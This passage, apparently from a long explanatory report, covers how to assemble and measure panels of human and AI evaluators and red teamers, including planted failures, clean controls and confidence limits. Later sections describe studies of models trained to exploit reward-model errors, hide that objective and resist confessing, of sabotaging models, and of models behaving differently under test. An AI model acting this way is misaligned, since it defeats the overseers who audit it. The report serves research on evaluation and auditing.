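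The greedy method typically goes wrong by starting with a broad evaluator who would be unnecessary if two narrower ones were chosen. Suppose one evaluator finds failures 1, 2, 4 and 5, another finds 1, 2 and 3, and a third finds 4, 5 and 6. The greedy method picks the first evaluator and then one of the others, which covers five failures. The second and third evaluators together would have covered all six. A hospital with a complete table can avoid this problem by comparing every possible panel. A computer can quickly check all 15,504 ways to choose five evaluators from 20. The greedy method is more useful when the pool is very large, or when an organisation can only try out one new evaluator at a time.

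When evaluators charge different prices, the guarantee no longer holds if the panel is chosen by picking whoever adds the most coverage per pound. A cheap evaluator who adds little can have the best ratio, and hiring them can leave too little money for a much better one.

### What someone who spans two fields is worth

The hospital could instead choose one expert for each plain failure: the pharmacist, the general physician and the translator. The table compares that panel with the greedy one.

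| Failure mode | Pharmacist, physician and translator | Clinician, pharmacist and translator |
|---|---|---|
| Plain dose error | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Missing emergency instruction | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Mistranslation | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Dose error caused by a mistranslated unit | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Average coverage | 0.80 | 0.85 |

The greedy panel wins because the bilingual clinician is much better at catching the interacting failure, which falls between the pharmacist's field and the translator's. The clinician is not the best evaluator for any of the three plain failures, and replacing the physician with the clinician makes the panel worse at noticing missing emergency instructions.

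Leaving that failure out of the table would reverse the result, giving 0.90 for the panel of single-field experts and 0.88 for the greedy panel. People who span two fields therefore tend to look mediocre in evaluations that list failures one specialty at a time.

The clinician's advantage also depends heavily on their chance of catching the interacting failure. If that chance were 0.2 instead of 0.6, the two panels would be practically tied, at 0.80 and 0.79. This is probably the entry the hospital knows least about, because interacting failures are rare and hard to plant.

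Both panels' coverage would be lower if their members tended to miss the same failures. In the extreme case, the weaker evaluators of each failure mode catch nothing that the strongest one misses. The greedy panel's coverage then falls from 0.85 to 0.73 and the other panel's from 0.80 to 0.70. The clinician still matters for the interacting failure, which the greedy panel would catch 60% of the time and the other panel 30%.

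The greedy guarantee still holds when evaluators miss the same failures, because under the union rule a report never adds more to a larger panel than to a smaller one. But the hospital can no longer calculate marginal coverage by multiplying entries from the table. It has to give the candidates the same set of cases with known failures and count what each finds that the others missed. For a similar reason, *The Coverage Selection Gap* uses greedy selection only as a diagnostic. Its version needs the reference criteria, which nobody has for a new task.

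### Why individual tests can pick the wrong team

Many organisations have only one score per candidate. *Team Performance with Test Scores* (Kleinberg and Raghu, 2015) discusses an example by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which the top scorers on an individual test do much worse as a team than people picked at random. The top scorers in this example think alike, so they bring fewer perspectives.

A different test for choosing members sometimes solves the problem. Suppose the value of a five-person red team is the severity of the worst failure that any member finds. One kind of tester always finds a failure of severity 3. Another finds one of severity 10 in a fifth of attempts and nothing in the rest, for an average of 2. Five of the steady testers score 3 as a team, while five of the erratic ones average 6.7. Kleinberg and Raghu prove that, in this situation, ranking candidates by the best result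 expected from each in several attempts always produces a team within a constant factor of the best one. Ranking them by average results can be worse by a factor as large as the number of members.

That result assumes that members perform independently and that only the best results count. Kleinberg and Raghu prove that for some kinds of teamwork, including some where members contribute different perspectives or gain from working together, no method of scoring members individually can reliably produce a nearly optimal team. In those cases, the organisation has to test combinations of members.

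### Choosing AI judges by what they add

Testing combinations of AI judges takes little computation. In *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) run every candidate judge once on a small set of cases with known answers. They then build a panel one judge at a time, adding whichever judge most reduces the panel's prediction error on held-out cases, and stop when no judge reduces it by more than a set amount. If a judge helps with only one kind of case, they consult it only on those cases.

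The method helped most on LLMBar, a test in which judges compare two answers and some pairs are designed to mislead. The best single judge was right 68.2% of the time, and a plain panel of all seven was right 66.9% of the time. The selected panel was right 73.3% of the time and used about 3.5 judges per case. On a set of ordinary chatbot comparisons, the method kept one judge, and using all seven would have slightly lowered accuracy. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, the full panel was better.

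Selection also protects a panel against duplicates. When Zhu and colleagues added four exact copies of one judge, their selection method ignored the copies. A method that weights judges by their estimated reliability did much worse with the copies, because it counted the same opinion five times.

These judges give verdicts on whole answers, so the results measure accuracy, not the share of failures found. Most of the judges are also small, older models. The specialist assignments that Zhu and colleagues list appeared in only five or six of ten random splits of the data, so a team with few labelled cases could easily pick the wrong specialist.

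*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) comes closer to measuring coverage. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by an AI model. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by another developer's model raised this to 56.7%. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer, so some of the gain may come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than the difference between the models. A small, cheap outside model did no better than the original model reviewing its own work.

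Organisations with no labelled cases can only guess which evaluators will complement each other. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) recommend mixing professions. They expect technical staff to find weaknesses in the model, policy experts to notice conflicts with regulation, and specialists in the field where the system is used to foresee harm in practice. This is a reasonable starting point, but they did not measure what each profession finds.

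### Separate reviews or one criterion each

In independent parallel review, every member examines everything alone and someone merges the reports. One member can then catch failures that another overlooks or doesn't recognise, but there are more false alarms and duplicates to sort out. If all four of the hospital's evaluators reviewed every answer this way, they would cover 91% of the failures.

Another arrangement gives each evaluator one criterion. People who form a good impression of one quality tend to rate other qualities higher too, which psychologists call the halo effect. For this reason, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) mainly uses AI judges that check one criterion at a time. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a related problem, in which an AI judge's verdict on one criterion changes depending on which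 other criteria it judges at the same time.

Dividing the criteria among evaluators ensures that someone looks for each listed failure, but usually only one person does. If the hospital assigned each failure mode to the evaluator best at catching it, coverage would be 0.775, or higher if a narrower task made evaluators more attentive. If it forgot to assign the interacting failure, coverage would fall to 0.625.

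Reviewers can also each read the whole document from a different point of view. Farrag (2026), in *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, cites inspection experiments from the 1990s in which teams organised this way found more faults. The hospital could ask everyone to read complete translated answers, with the pharmacist focusing on doses and the translator on meaning. Each failure would then have a main reviewer, but the others could still notice it.

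### Letting the panel deliberate

Discussion can preserve a finding that others would have dismissed. For example, a pharmacist may recognise an overdose once a translator explains that a translated instruction says "teaspoons". Working alone, they might not have reported it. Greedy selection based on individual results can't predict this kind of gain.

But discussion can lead a panel to drop a correct finding. The inspection research that Farrag cites found that meetings sometimes discarded faults that individual readers had reported. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), AI judges looked for errors in other models' reasoning and a moderator led them to a joint verdict. Discussion removed unfounded claims when the panel was unreliable. With a panel of strong models, though, pooling all the judges' claims caught more of the errors than the joint verdict did.

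Whether discussion helps a panel reach the truth may depend on how much its members differ. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues had people and AI models read arguments for two conflicting claims about science or technology and choose the correct one. When similar AI judges discussed their answers, judges in a correct minority gave up the right answer more often than judges in a mistaken minority adopted it, even though the correct minority had been more confident. Diverse panels showed the opposite pattern. None of the group methods significantly improved the AI judges' accuracy. Among people, the best method, a weighted vote, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

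That experiment offered only two possible answers, so it is better evidence of how panels settle disputes than of how they discover failures. Still, it takes little effort to have members write down their findings before they talk and to keep the original lists. Another opinion can strongly influence an expert. In a mammogram study cited by Abou Mrad and colleagues, incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists.

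### Sending difficult cases to specialists

Specialists' time is expensive, so many organisations have a cheaper evaluator review everything and pass on the difficult cases. This addresses gaps in the first evaluator's knowledge, but only when that evaluator recognises a case as difficult. If the first evaluator recognises a fraction *r* of the failures as needing a specialist, and the specialist catches a fraction *s* of those, the specialist finds only *r* × *s* of all the failures.

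Suppose the hospital's general physician reviews every answer and sends suspected mistranslations to the translator. The translator catches 90% of the mistranslations they see, but the physician can't read the translated text and has no reason to suspect any particular answer. So *r* is close to zero, and the panel catches few more mistranslations than it would without the translator.

The hospital could instead send every translated answer to the translator. This works because the language of an answer is known before anyone reviews it. A rule for assigning answers has to use information that is already available, such as the topic, the result of an automated check or a disagreement between earlier judges. Zhu and colleagues set the same requirement for their AI judges. A rule that sends "unsafe answers" to a safety specialist can't be applied to new cases, because the specialist is the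 one who determines which answers are unsafe.

Disagreement among judges is a convenient signal, but it misses cases that all of them get wrong in the same way. *JuryProbe* (2026) therefore estimates which claims a panel of AI judges is likely to have wrongly accepted together, and has those claims checked against evidence. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that clinicians also review random samples of the cases nobody flagged and the cases on which the judges agreed. The clinicians should not know the earlier verdict.

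### Instructions decide where people look

A well-chosen panel can still spend its time on the wrong attacks. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Application* compares two ways of spending 50 hours on red teaming. Fifty people can spend an hour each trying many kinds of attack, or five experts can spend ten hours each on a single kind. The larger group covers more kinds of attack, while the experts are more likely to find failures that take long, carefully built conversations. The chapter recommends writing down in advance which kinds of attack to try, how many times, and how difficult the attempts should be.

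Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, an early Google DeepMind project, put this kind of plan into each red teamer's instructions. A program generated every task by combining up to five settings:

- the safety rule that the red teamer should get the chatbot to break
- how aggressive the attempt should be
- the kind of use to imitate, such as searching for information
- a topic, which the red teamer chose before starting
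- for hate speech and stereotypes, the group to target

In January 2024, 225 people held 8,360 conversations with a Google chatbot under these instructions. Weidinger and colleagues sorted a sample of them by subject, along with samples from two earlier red-teaming projects with more open instructions. Three groups covering bias against women, racism and medicine made up 56% of the sampled *STAR* conversations, compared with 9% and 7% in the other two projects. But only one of the 3,976 sampled *STAR* conversations was in the mathematics group, compared with 359 of 3,883 from the hacker conference DEF CON. The instructions moved the red teamers' attention to the intended subjects and away from others.

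The same table includes conversations that users flagged because a chatbot behaved badly. About 44% of these were in two groups, one mostly about advice and recommendations and the other about software and images. Fewer than 1% of the conversations from the three red-teaming projects were in either group. The comparison is rough because users flag many things that are not safety failures, but it suggests that all three projects rarely covered the situations where ordinary users ran into trouble.

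Combining settings also helped red teamers find interacting failures. The chatbot's tendency to produce hate speech or stereotypes about a group defined by both race and gender was not the sum of its tendencies for each, so red teamers who tested race and gender separately would have missed this. But people can keep only so many settings in mind, and Weidinger and colleagues warn that experts may find it harder to use their expertise under such detailed instructions.

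### Matching raters and settling disagreements

*STAR* also matched raters to the subject of each conversation. Medical professionals rated medical conversations, and members of the targeted group usually rated those about hate speech and stereotypes. Group members judged that the chatbot had broken the relevant rule in 45% of conversations. For outsiders, the paper's text gives 30% and its table 39%. The higher figure is more plausible, because the table also gives 41% for outsiders on each of the two rules separately. The difference was clear for hate speech (50% against 41%) but could have been due to chance for stereotypes (44% against 41%).

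Raters from the group objected more often to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes, while outsiders objected more often to conversations in which the chatbot failed to challenge a user's prejudice. A panel with both would probably report more problems than a panel with only one. Matching made no significant difference to red teamers' success at drawing out harmful answers, so it may be more useful for recognising harm than for provoking it.

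Two people rated each conversation on a four-point scale and explained their ratings. If they differed by at least two points, an arbitrator read the conversation and both explanations and added a third rating. The team kept all three ratings, which preserved minority views that a majority vote would have discarded. Arbitration has the same weakness as other forms of routing, because the arbitrator never sees a conversation if both raters overlook its problem.

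### How much does the wording matter?

In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of instructions by giving different ones to the same red teamer, an AI model. They reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, then took instructions from five exercises and rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which produced 45 versions. The model generated 100 attacks from each version, and the team tried every attack on five models, including the attacker itself, for a total of 22,500 attempts. Another AI model judged which attempts succeeded.

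| Feature of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Broad, intermediate or very specific harm | 18.3%, 16.1%, 17.3% |
| Short, medium or long | 18.0%, 14.9%, 19.2% |
| With or without examples | 21.7%, 14.4% |
| With or without a definition of harm | 15.1%, 18.7% |

The averages for specific instructions hide opposite effects. Naming a particular harm helped the attacker with psychological harm but not with physical harm. On the most protected model, 13.9% of attacks succeeded when the instructions mentioned only "physical harm", compared with 5.3% when they named a particular kind, such as making a poison. The model probably recognised and refused the more explicit requests. An exercise limited to the named harm would have made this model look safer than one that let the attacker choose the harm.

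The figures for examples and definitions are weaker evidence than the 22,500 attempts might suggest. Each of the five original texts either had examples or didn't, so the comparison is between a few texts that differ in other ways too. The study also counts successful attacks rather than distinct failure modes.

A typical change of harm altered the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, almost as much as a typical change of target model (1.31). Feffer and colleagues conclude that a red team's coverage is largely a design decision, and that its results cannot be interpreted without knowing the instructions it was given.

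### Fresh eyes and missing context

Organisations often want a reviewer who took no part in the work, because people and AI models can grow attached to their own decisions. Song's earlier paper *Cross-Context Review* (2026) found that an AI model reviewing its own work a second time did better in a new session than in the same one. But a new reviewer may lack the information needed to notice a mistake.

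Farrag separated these two effects with 47 software design documents. An AI model inserted nine defects into each and, in another session, wrote a conversation in which a developer and an AI assistant supposedly agreed on the design. Some defects were omissions of decisions made in the conversation. Others contradicted the conversation. For example, one document let chat commands expire after five minutes when the developer had asked for 60 seconds. The rest were visible in the document itself, such as a list of twelve events described as ten. The same model then reviewed each document in a new session, with or without the conversation.

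| Defect | Found with the conversation | Found without it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision left out | 94.8% | 62.4% |
| Contradiction of the agreement | 98.3% | 0.2% |
| Visible in the document | 87.5% | 88.4% |

The 0.2% is to be expected, because Farrag had discarded any contradictions that a reviewer could detect from the document alone. The omitted decisions were not filtered this way, so they better show what a reviewer misses without context. Reading the conversation also did not noticeably distract the reviewer from visible defects. In a test with 15 of the documents, the reviewer still found 92% of the omitted decisions when the conversation was about 10,000 words long.

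A more elaborate process did not make up for the missing context. Without the conversation, a Google tool with five review stages, each with its own role, found 44.9% of all defects. A single review found 50.4% in about a fifth of the time. Three separate reviews by the same model found 54.4% between them, also in less time than the tool, but they produced about 69 findings to read, compared with the tool's 21. The tool's final summary was part of the problem, since counting the reports from earlier stages as well would have raised its share to 52.0%, though with more false matches.

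AI models inserted the defects, reviewed the documents and judged the results, and the conversations stated each decision clearly once. Real discussions are messier, and people change their minds. A reviewer who hasn't seen the conversation can also judge whether the document makes sense on its own, which an informed reviewer can't. A team can get both kinds of information by asking a new reviewer to explain the document before giving them the record of what the developers agreed.

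## How can a panel's coverage be measured?

Measuring a panel's coverage requires knowing how many failures there were to find. Capture–recapture estimates that number from the overlap between evaluators' findings, but it can't count failures that all of them miss. A more direct method is to plant known failures and see how many the panel reports. Software testers have measured their tests this way for about 50 years.

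The hospital could take 100 correct translated answers, change "millilitres" to "teaspoons" in each, and mix them into the panel's ordinary work. Each planted failure needs the unchanged answer as a control, because a reviewer who flags both versions has not detected the error. The planted failures also have to resemble real ones, because a panel that catches crude errors may still miss subtle ones. A person who has seen one version may recognise the other, so the hospital should give them to different reviewers. An AI judge can read both versions, each in a new session.

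### Why every planted failure needs a clean control

Without clean controls, an evaluator can get credit for detecting failures it cannot see. *trajectory-judge* demonstrates this with a simulated customer-support desk, where a scripted agent handles refund requests correctly. A program made faulty runs by changing one step of a correct run, for example by skipping the refund eligibility check. The test set contained 300 faulty runs, 50 for each of six types of fault, and 100 clean runs.

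One AI judge read only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. Four types of fault left the reply unchanged, so the judge could not detect them. It still flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with each of these faults, and it flagged the clean versions just as often. A second judge used the same model but read every step, with instructions to check each one. The table shows how often each judge flagged faulty runs and, after the comma, how many percentage points more often it flagged them than their clean versions.

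| Fault | Judge that read only the reply | Judge that checked every step |
|---|---|---|
| Four types that left the reply unchanged | 34% to 76%, 0 points | 100%, 100 points |
| Agent stopped too early | 100%, 66 points | 96%, 96 points |
| Agent added an invented promise to its reply | 50%, 16 points | 18%, 18 points |

The difference in points measures detection better. On invented promises, most of the first judge's flags were unrelated to the promise, even though it seems almost three times as good as the second judge.

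A judge may flag clean runs much more often for some types of request than others, so its average across all clean runs is not an adequate baseline. The first judge flagged 33% of all clean runs, and subtracting that from its 76% catch rate would credit it with 43 points of detection. But it flagged 13 of 17 clean full-price refunds and none of the 50 clean runs about expired, non-refundable or wrongly claimed orders. Faults that can occur only during a refund therefore had the highest catch rates. Comparing each faulty run with its own clean version removes this effect.

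Clean controls are especially important for panels that use the union rule. Suppose three reviewers each flag 30% of answers at random. Together they will flag 66% of the planted failures, and six such reviewers will flag 88%. The panel seems to gain coverage as it grows, although its reviewers are only guessing. Clean controls show this because the panel flags them at the same rates.

The number of clean controls also matters, because a small number leaves the false alarm rate uncertain. The judge that checked every step flagged none of the 100 clean runs, but its actual false alarm rate could be as high as 3.6% (the upper end of the 95% confidence interval). If 5% of real runs were faulty, between 55% and 100% of its flags would be correct, depending on that rate.

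### Do planted failures resemble real ones?

The same support desk shows how much the choice of planted failures can matter. When an AI model replaced the scripted agent for 60 requests, a rule-based checker found failures in 13 runs, all of which had stopped too early. The judge that checked every step caught only six of them, but it caught 44 of the 50 planted early stops in the same round of tests. In those planted runs, the agent ended by asking the customer to wait. In all seven real failures that the judge missed, the agent had looked up the order and then replied as if it had resolved the request. Thirteen failures are a small sample, but a company that relied on the planted runs would probably have expected the judge to catch about 11 of them.

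Planted failures can also be less varied than their number suggests. The 50 invented promises used only four different sentences. The judge that checked every step caught one of them, an apology with a voucher, all eight times it appeared, but caught the other three only once in 42 appearances combined. Its 18% detection rate therefore depends mostly on how often the program chose the voucher sentence. Fifty different promises would have given a more reliable result.

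How well a judge appears to detect missing facts also depends on how completely researchers remove them from a clinical note. Fox and colleagues' best single-request judge scored the flawed note below its clean version at a rate of 0.69 when the fact was completely gone, 0.61 when a fragment remained, and 0.53 when the note still stated the fact elsewhere. Guessing would give 0.5. A test that used only complete deletions would have made the judge look better than one that included all three kinds.

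*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes a use of planted failures at MagicSchool, which sells AI tools to schools. The company's 21 AI judges, each looking for one kind of failure, raised far too many false alarms. After the team changed the judges' models, instructions and voting rules, flags on a set of test cases fell from 4,002 to 88, and the share that were correct rose from 0.6% to 49%. To check that the judges had not become too lenient, the team wrote 570 examples of severe failures, and the revised judges caught all of them.

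That result is reassuring about obvious failures but shows little about borderline ones. Under the new instructions, ten of the judges were to pass a response if the violation was a matter of opinion. The team had kept only clear violations as planted examples, so these could not show how many borderline failures the judges now let through. The team also rejected any version of its most critical judges that missed a severe example, so the perfect score partly reflects how it selected the judges. The smallest set had only 12 examples, and catching all 12 is consistent with a true detection probability as low as 73.5%. Rohlfs and colleagues describe the result as a check on severe cases, not an estimate of recall in real use.

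Planting errors is most useful for failures that are too rare to study otherwise. *ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) tested whether automated checks could find conceptual errors in AI solutions to engineering problems. Experts had labelled every step of 300 solutions, but 175 of the 178 wrong steps in solutions with correct answers were calculation slips. So the team planted 60 conceptual errors, each misstating a rule or formula without changing any number. An AI judge got credit only if it flagged the altered step and passed the original.

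The checks that recalculated the numbers caught none of the 60 conceptual errors, and adding more checks of that kind would not have helped. Each of the four AI judges caught at most about a third of these errors.

Human experts did much better in another part of the project, but on a different kind of error. Three experts in each of five branches of engineering reviewed problem templates, including four per branch with a planted mistake. Every expert rejected all four, for 60 correct rejections in total. The planted mistakes were numerical, such as a wrong constant or unit conversion, and each expert had worked through an example by hand before seeing the official solution. The experts also knew that some templates contained planted mistakes, which may have made them more careful than usual. Their perfect score does not show that they would have noticed a misstated rule behind a correct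 number.

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested how well people supervise an AI judge by planting errors in its scores. Each error was at least two points on a five-point scale. Twelve experts with teaching experience rated 12 educational videos, first alone and then with the judge's scores and reasons. On average, the experts caught 44% of the 26 planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the judge's correct scores. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors.

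These figures may overstate how well experts catch a judge's natural mistakes. Dong and colleagues removed planted errors that an expert could not check by watching the video, but some real errors take outside knowledge to catch, and the experts most needed help with those. In one biology video, the narrator placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase of cell division. The AI judge caught the error, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they didn't know enough to judge it.

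Tests for interacting failures need more than one control. In the earlier example, the photograph of spoiled food and the request to serve it are dangerous only in combination. An evaluator that flags every photograph of spoiled food would catch this case and correctly leave the fresh-food control unflagged. A second control, with a harmless request to describe the spoiled food, would expose the evaluator's mistake. A full test would include all four combinations, pairing fresh and spoiled food with requests to serve it and to describe it.

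### Planting a problem in a whole model

A team that investigates a whole model has to choose what to examine, which questions to ask and which tools to use, whereas a reviewer who checks one answer at a time already knows where to look. Researchers can test how well a team makes these choices by training a model to have a known problem and asking the team to find it.

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes such a test with four teams. It used the same model that the company's auditing agents later investigated. Researchers had trained the model on descriptions of 52 fictional errors in reward models, and it had learned to give whatever answers would score well according to those descriptions. Each team had to explain what caused one strange behaviour and list the other behaviours with the same cause.

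Three teams found the hidden objective and the full list. They could search a sample of the model's training data, which contained documents describing the errors. The fourth team had no access to this data and failed. One researcher on the most successful team found the documents in 90 minutes.

The result suggests that access can matter more than the number of people looking. But Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from four teams, and real models may not have a small set of documents that explains what is wrong with them. All four teams also investigated the same model and knew that something was wrong with it, so the results cannot show how often a team would report a hidden objective in a harmless model.

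Treutlein and colleagues included two harmless models as controls in Anthropic's January 2026 test of open saboteurs. Within two hours, the researcher working with an auditing agent put the chance of sabotage above 97% for the three saboteurs and below 50% for each of the controls.

The agent's overall report and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual conversations almost always noted the sabotage, but this evidence was lost when the agent combined thousands of conversations into a report. The researcher recovered it by reading the most suspicious conversations directly. A panel can also lose findings when someone merges its members' reports, so a test of the panel should count both what each member notices and what reaches the final report.

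An audit that catches all three saboteurs may still have a fairly low detection probability. If it had only a 37% chance of catching each one, it would catch all three about 5% of the time.

The way researchers plant a problem can change the result as much as the choice of evaluator. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues report that the auditing agent succeeded in an average of 51.3% of investigations of the easiest group of models, but only 22.2% for the hardest group. The easiest models had learned the same behaviours as the hardest, but from documents describing those behaviours instead of from example conversations, and had received less effective training against confessing.

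These differences affected which tools seemed useful. Tools that examine a model's internal activity raised the agent's average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group. On the models trained more effectively not to confess, the same tools lowered it by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points. A company that tested its auditors only on the easiest models might therefore adopt tools that make its audits worse. Nobody knows which kind of model with a planted problem most resembles a future model with a real one, so Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing auditors on many kinds.

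They also point out that the planted behaviours may be easier to find than problems that develop gradually during ordinary training. But an audit of a model with planted behaviours can look less successful than it was, because the original model had quirks of its own. An auditor who reported one of those would have found a real problem but received no credit.

### What a report of no failures shows

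If a panel examines *n* independent cases and finds nothing, the system may still fail occasionally. When the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that none of the *n* cases contains a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If 300 cases produce no failures, the failure rate is at most about 1%, with 95% confidence.

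The rule assumes that the panel would have noticed any failure that occurred. If it detects only a share *s* of failures, a case produces a correct report with probability *sp*, and the limit becomes

*p* ≈ 3/(*ns*).

If an evaluator catches a fifth of failures and finds none in 300 cases, the failure rate could still be as high as 5%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 1,500 cases without a detected failure.

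The limit also differs by failure mode, because an evaluator is more likely to detect some failures than others. The table applies the formula to the invented hospital, assuming that the reviewers examine 300 translated answers and find nothing wrong. Each entry is the highest failure rate still plausible after this result. The panel's figures assume that its members miss failures independently.

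| Failure mode | Pharmacist alone | Bilingual clinician, pharmacist and translator |
|---|---|---|
| Plain dose error | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Missing emergency instruction | 3.3% | 1.4% |
| Mistranslation | No limit | 1.0% |
| Dose error caused by a mistranslated unit | 5.0% | 1.3% |

The pharmacist can't recognise mistranslations, so all 300 answers could contain one. Adding the other two reviewers hardly changes the limit for plain dose errors, but it provides a useful limit for mistranslations. No number of clean reports would provide a useful limit for a failure that nobody on the panel could recognise.

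The detection probability is usually uncertain too. For the automated system that checked the coffee-ordering agent, the confidence interval ran from 6% to 55%. If that system found no failures in 300 cases, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 1.8% with a detection probability of 55%, but 17% with a detection probability of 6%.

### How many independent trials?

The rule of three also requires independent cases, and test prompts often are not. Developers may write many variations of the same request, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. Kaur recommends a rough correction that divides the number of prompts by

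1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the average number of prompts in a group of variations and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a group. Suppose a benchmark of 520 prompts consists of groups of 25, with a correlation of 0.1. The divisor is 3.4, so the prompts are worth about 153 independent ones. A clean result would then limit the failure rate to about 2%, compared with 0.57% if all 520 were independent.

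Counting trials is harder for red teams. If an expert sends 100 messages, choosing each after reading the previous answer, the messages depend on each other and count as one trial. To repeat the trial independently, another expert would have to start without knowing what the first had tried.

A few such trials can still be strong evidence if the red team rarely succeeds against safe models. Let *q*₁ be the chance that it draws harmful behaviour from an unsafe model, and *q*₀ the chance that it does so from an acceptable one. After *n* unsuccessful trials, the odds that the model is unsafe change by a factor of

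[(1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀)]ⁿ.

In Kaur's illustration, a team has a 90% chance of breaking an unsafe model in each trial and a 10% chance of breaking an acceptable one. One unsuccessful trial reduces the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If the team's chance of breaking an acceptable model is 85% instead, five unsuccessful trials reduce those odds by a factor of less than eight. A team that breaks most acceptable models provides only weak evidence that a model is acceptable when it fails to break it.

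Measuring *q*₁ requires a model known to have the dangerous capability, and measuring *q*₀ requires an acceptable one. These models serve the same purposes as the planted failure and the clean control, but for a whole model. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build models with known capabilities but almost never publish how often their red teams succeed against them. If the model under investigation behaves differently when its inputs look like a test, the measured rates will make an unsuccessful attempt seem like stronger evidence than it is.

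How much evidence an organisation needs depends on how harmful a wrong decision would be. Suppose a regulator judges that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If an unsafe model fails on 1% of prompts and a safe one on 0.5%, the regulator needs to see 915 prompts without a failure before approving the release. If both rates are 100 times lower, it needs about 92,000. Using more sensitive evaluators or better-targeted tests would then be more practical than adding prompts.

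Clean results also apply only to the kinds of input in the test. Kaur compared two public safety benchmarks with about 9,000 questions from ordinary chatbot users and found that the benchmark prompts resembled each other much more than they resembled the users' questions. This may be reasonable for a benchmark of deliberate attacks, but a clean result on it doesn't show that the failure rate is low in everyday use.

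### Reviewing what nobody flagged

Planted failures show what evaluators can catch, but not how many real failures they miss in daily work. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend a random review of unflagged cases, which can be used to estimate that number.

Suppose a judge reads 10,000 clinical notes and flags 300, and clinicians confirm that 120 of those contain a failure. The clinicians then review a random 500 of the other 9,700 notes and find failures in five, or 1%. This suggests the judge missed about 97 failures, so its coverage is 120 out of 217, or 55%. Because the estimate depends on only five notes, the true figure could be from about 35% to 79%. If the clinicians overlook half of the failures in the notes that the judge passed, the judge missed about twice as many as estimated, and its coverage falls to 38%.

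Random review uses real failures, so their realism isn't in doubt, but it works poorly for rare ones. If only two of the 9,700 notes lacked an emergency instruction, a random sample of 500 would miss both about 90% of the time. The hospital would learn more about such failures by planting them. It should also review cases that clinicians chose because the risk was high, but keep those results separate, since failures are probably more common there than in the notes as a whole.

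Besides the counts of misses and false alarms, which an agreement figure can hide, Abou Mrad and colleagues want a report on an AI judge to include:

- the exact version of the model and its full instructions
- the criteria that the team considered but left out of the rubric
- the detection and false alarm rates that the team decided in advance to require
- how the team handled excluded cases and unusable verdicts
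- for a panel, how often its judges disagreed and how often they made the same errors

The last item is especially useful for deciding whether to add another judge. If the clinicians' ratings are only a comparison, not an agreed answer key, the report should describe the results as agreement with clinicians rather than detection.

The judge's exact version matters because a judge can change even when the system it evaluates does not. At MagicSchool, the share of responses that passed the check for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in one day after a supplier upgraded the judge's model. Rohlfs and colleagues had to spend time confirming that the responses had not become worse. Scoring a fixed set of cases with known answers after every upgrade would help a team notice such changes quickly.

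Reports also need to state what they are counting. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model, which states that four of 328 test prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The company had generated five responses to each prompt, but the report doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640. A reader can therefore estimate how many prompts can produce a harmful response, but not how often a user would receive one.

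## Who evaluates frontier AI systems, and how is the work divided?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. They can fail in so many ways that several kinds of evaluator share the work. Developers test their own models, and some also hire outside specialists to examine a single risk, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Government institutes run their own tests. Audits of a whole company, including its security and how it decides to release a model, are still mostly a proposal.

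| Evaluator | Main subject | What they can usually see | What they are likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | The company's models and safeguards | Models, training data and internal documents | Failures that its habits or managers steer it away from |
| Outside specialist | One kind of risk | Often only what a paying customer sees | Failures that involve another risk or an internal system |
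| Government institute | Dangerous capabilities | Sometimes a model's written reasoning and internal documents | Weaknesses in how the company is run |
| Auditor of the whole company | Models, computing hardware and governance together | Whatever the contract allows | Details that only a specialist would recognise |

The last column is an inference from the other two, but outsiders' access is better documented. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed outside assessments as of December 2025. Most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. Assessments were usually one-off, and companies often updated a system without letting evaluators reassess it. A few government institutes had more access. The UK government's AI Security Institute is among those that test models before release, and its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes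 its evaluation team as one of the largest in the world.

### Why developers hire outsiders

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of leading developers, gives three reasons for using outside assessors: confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

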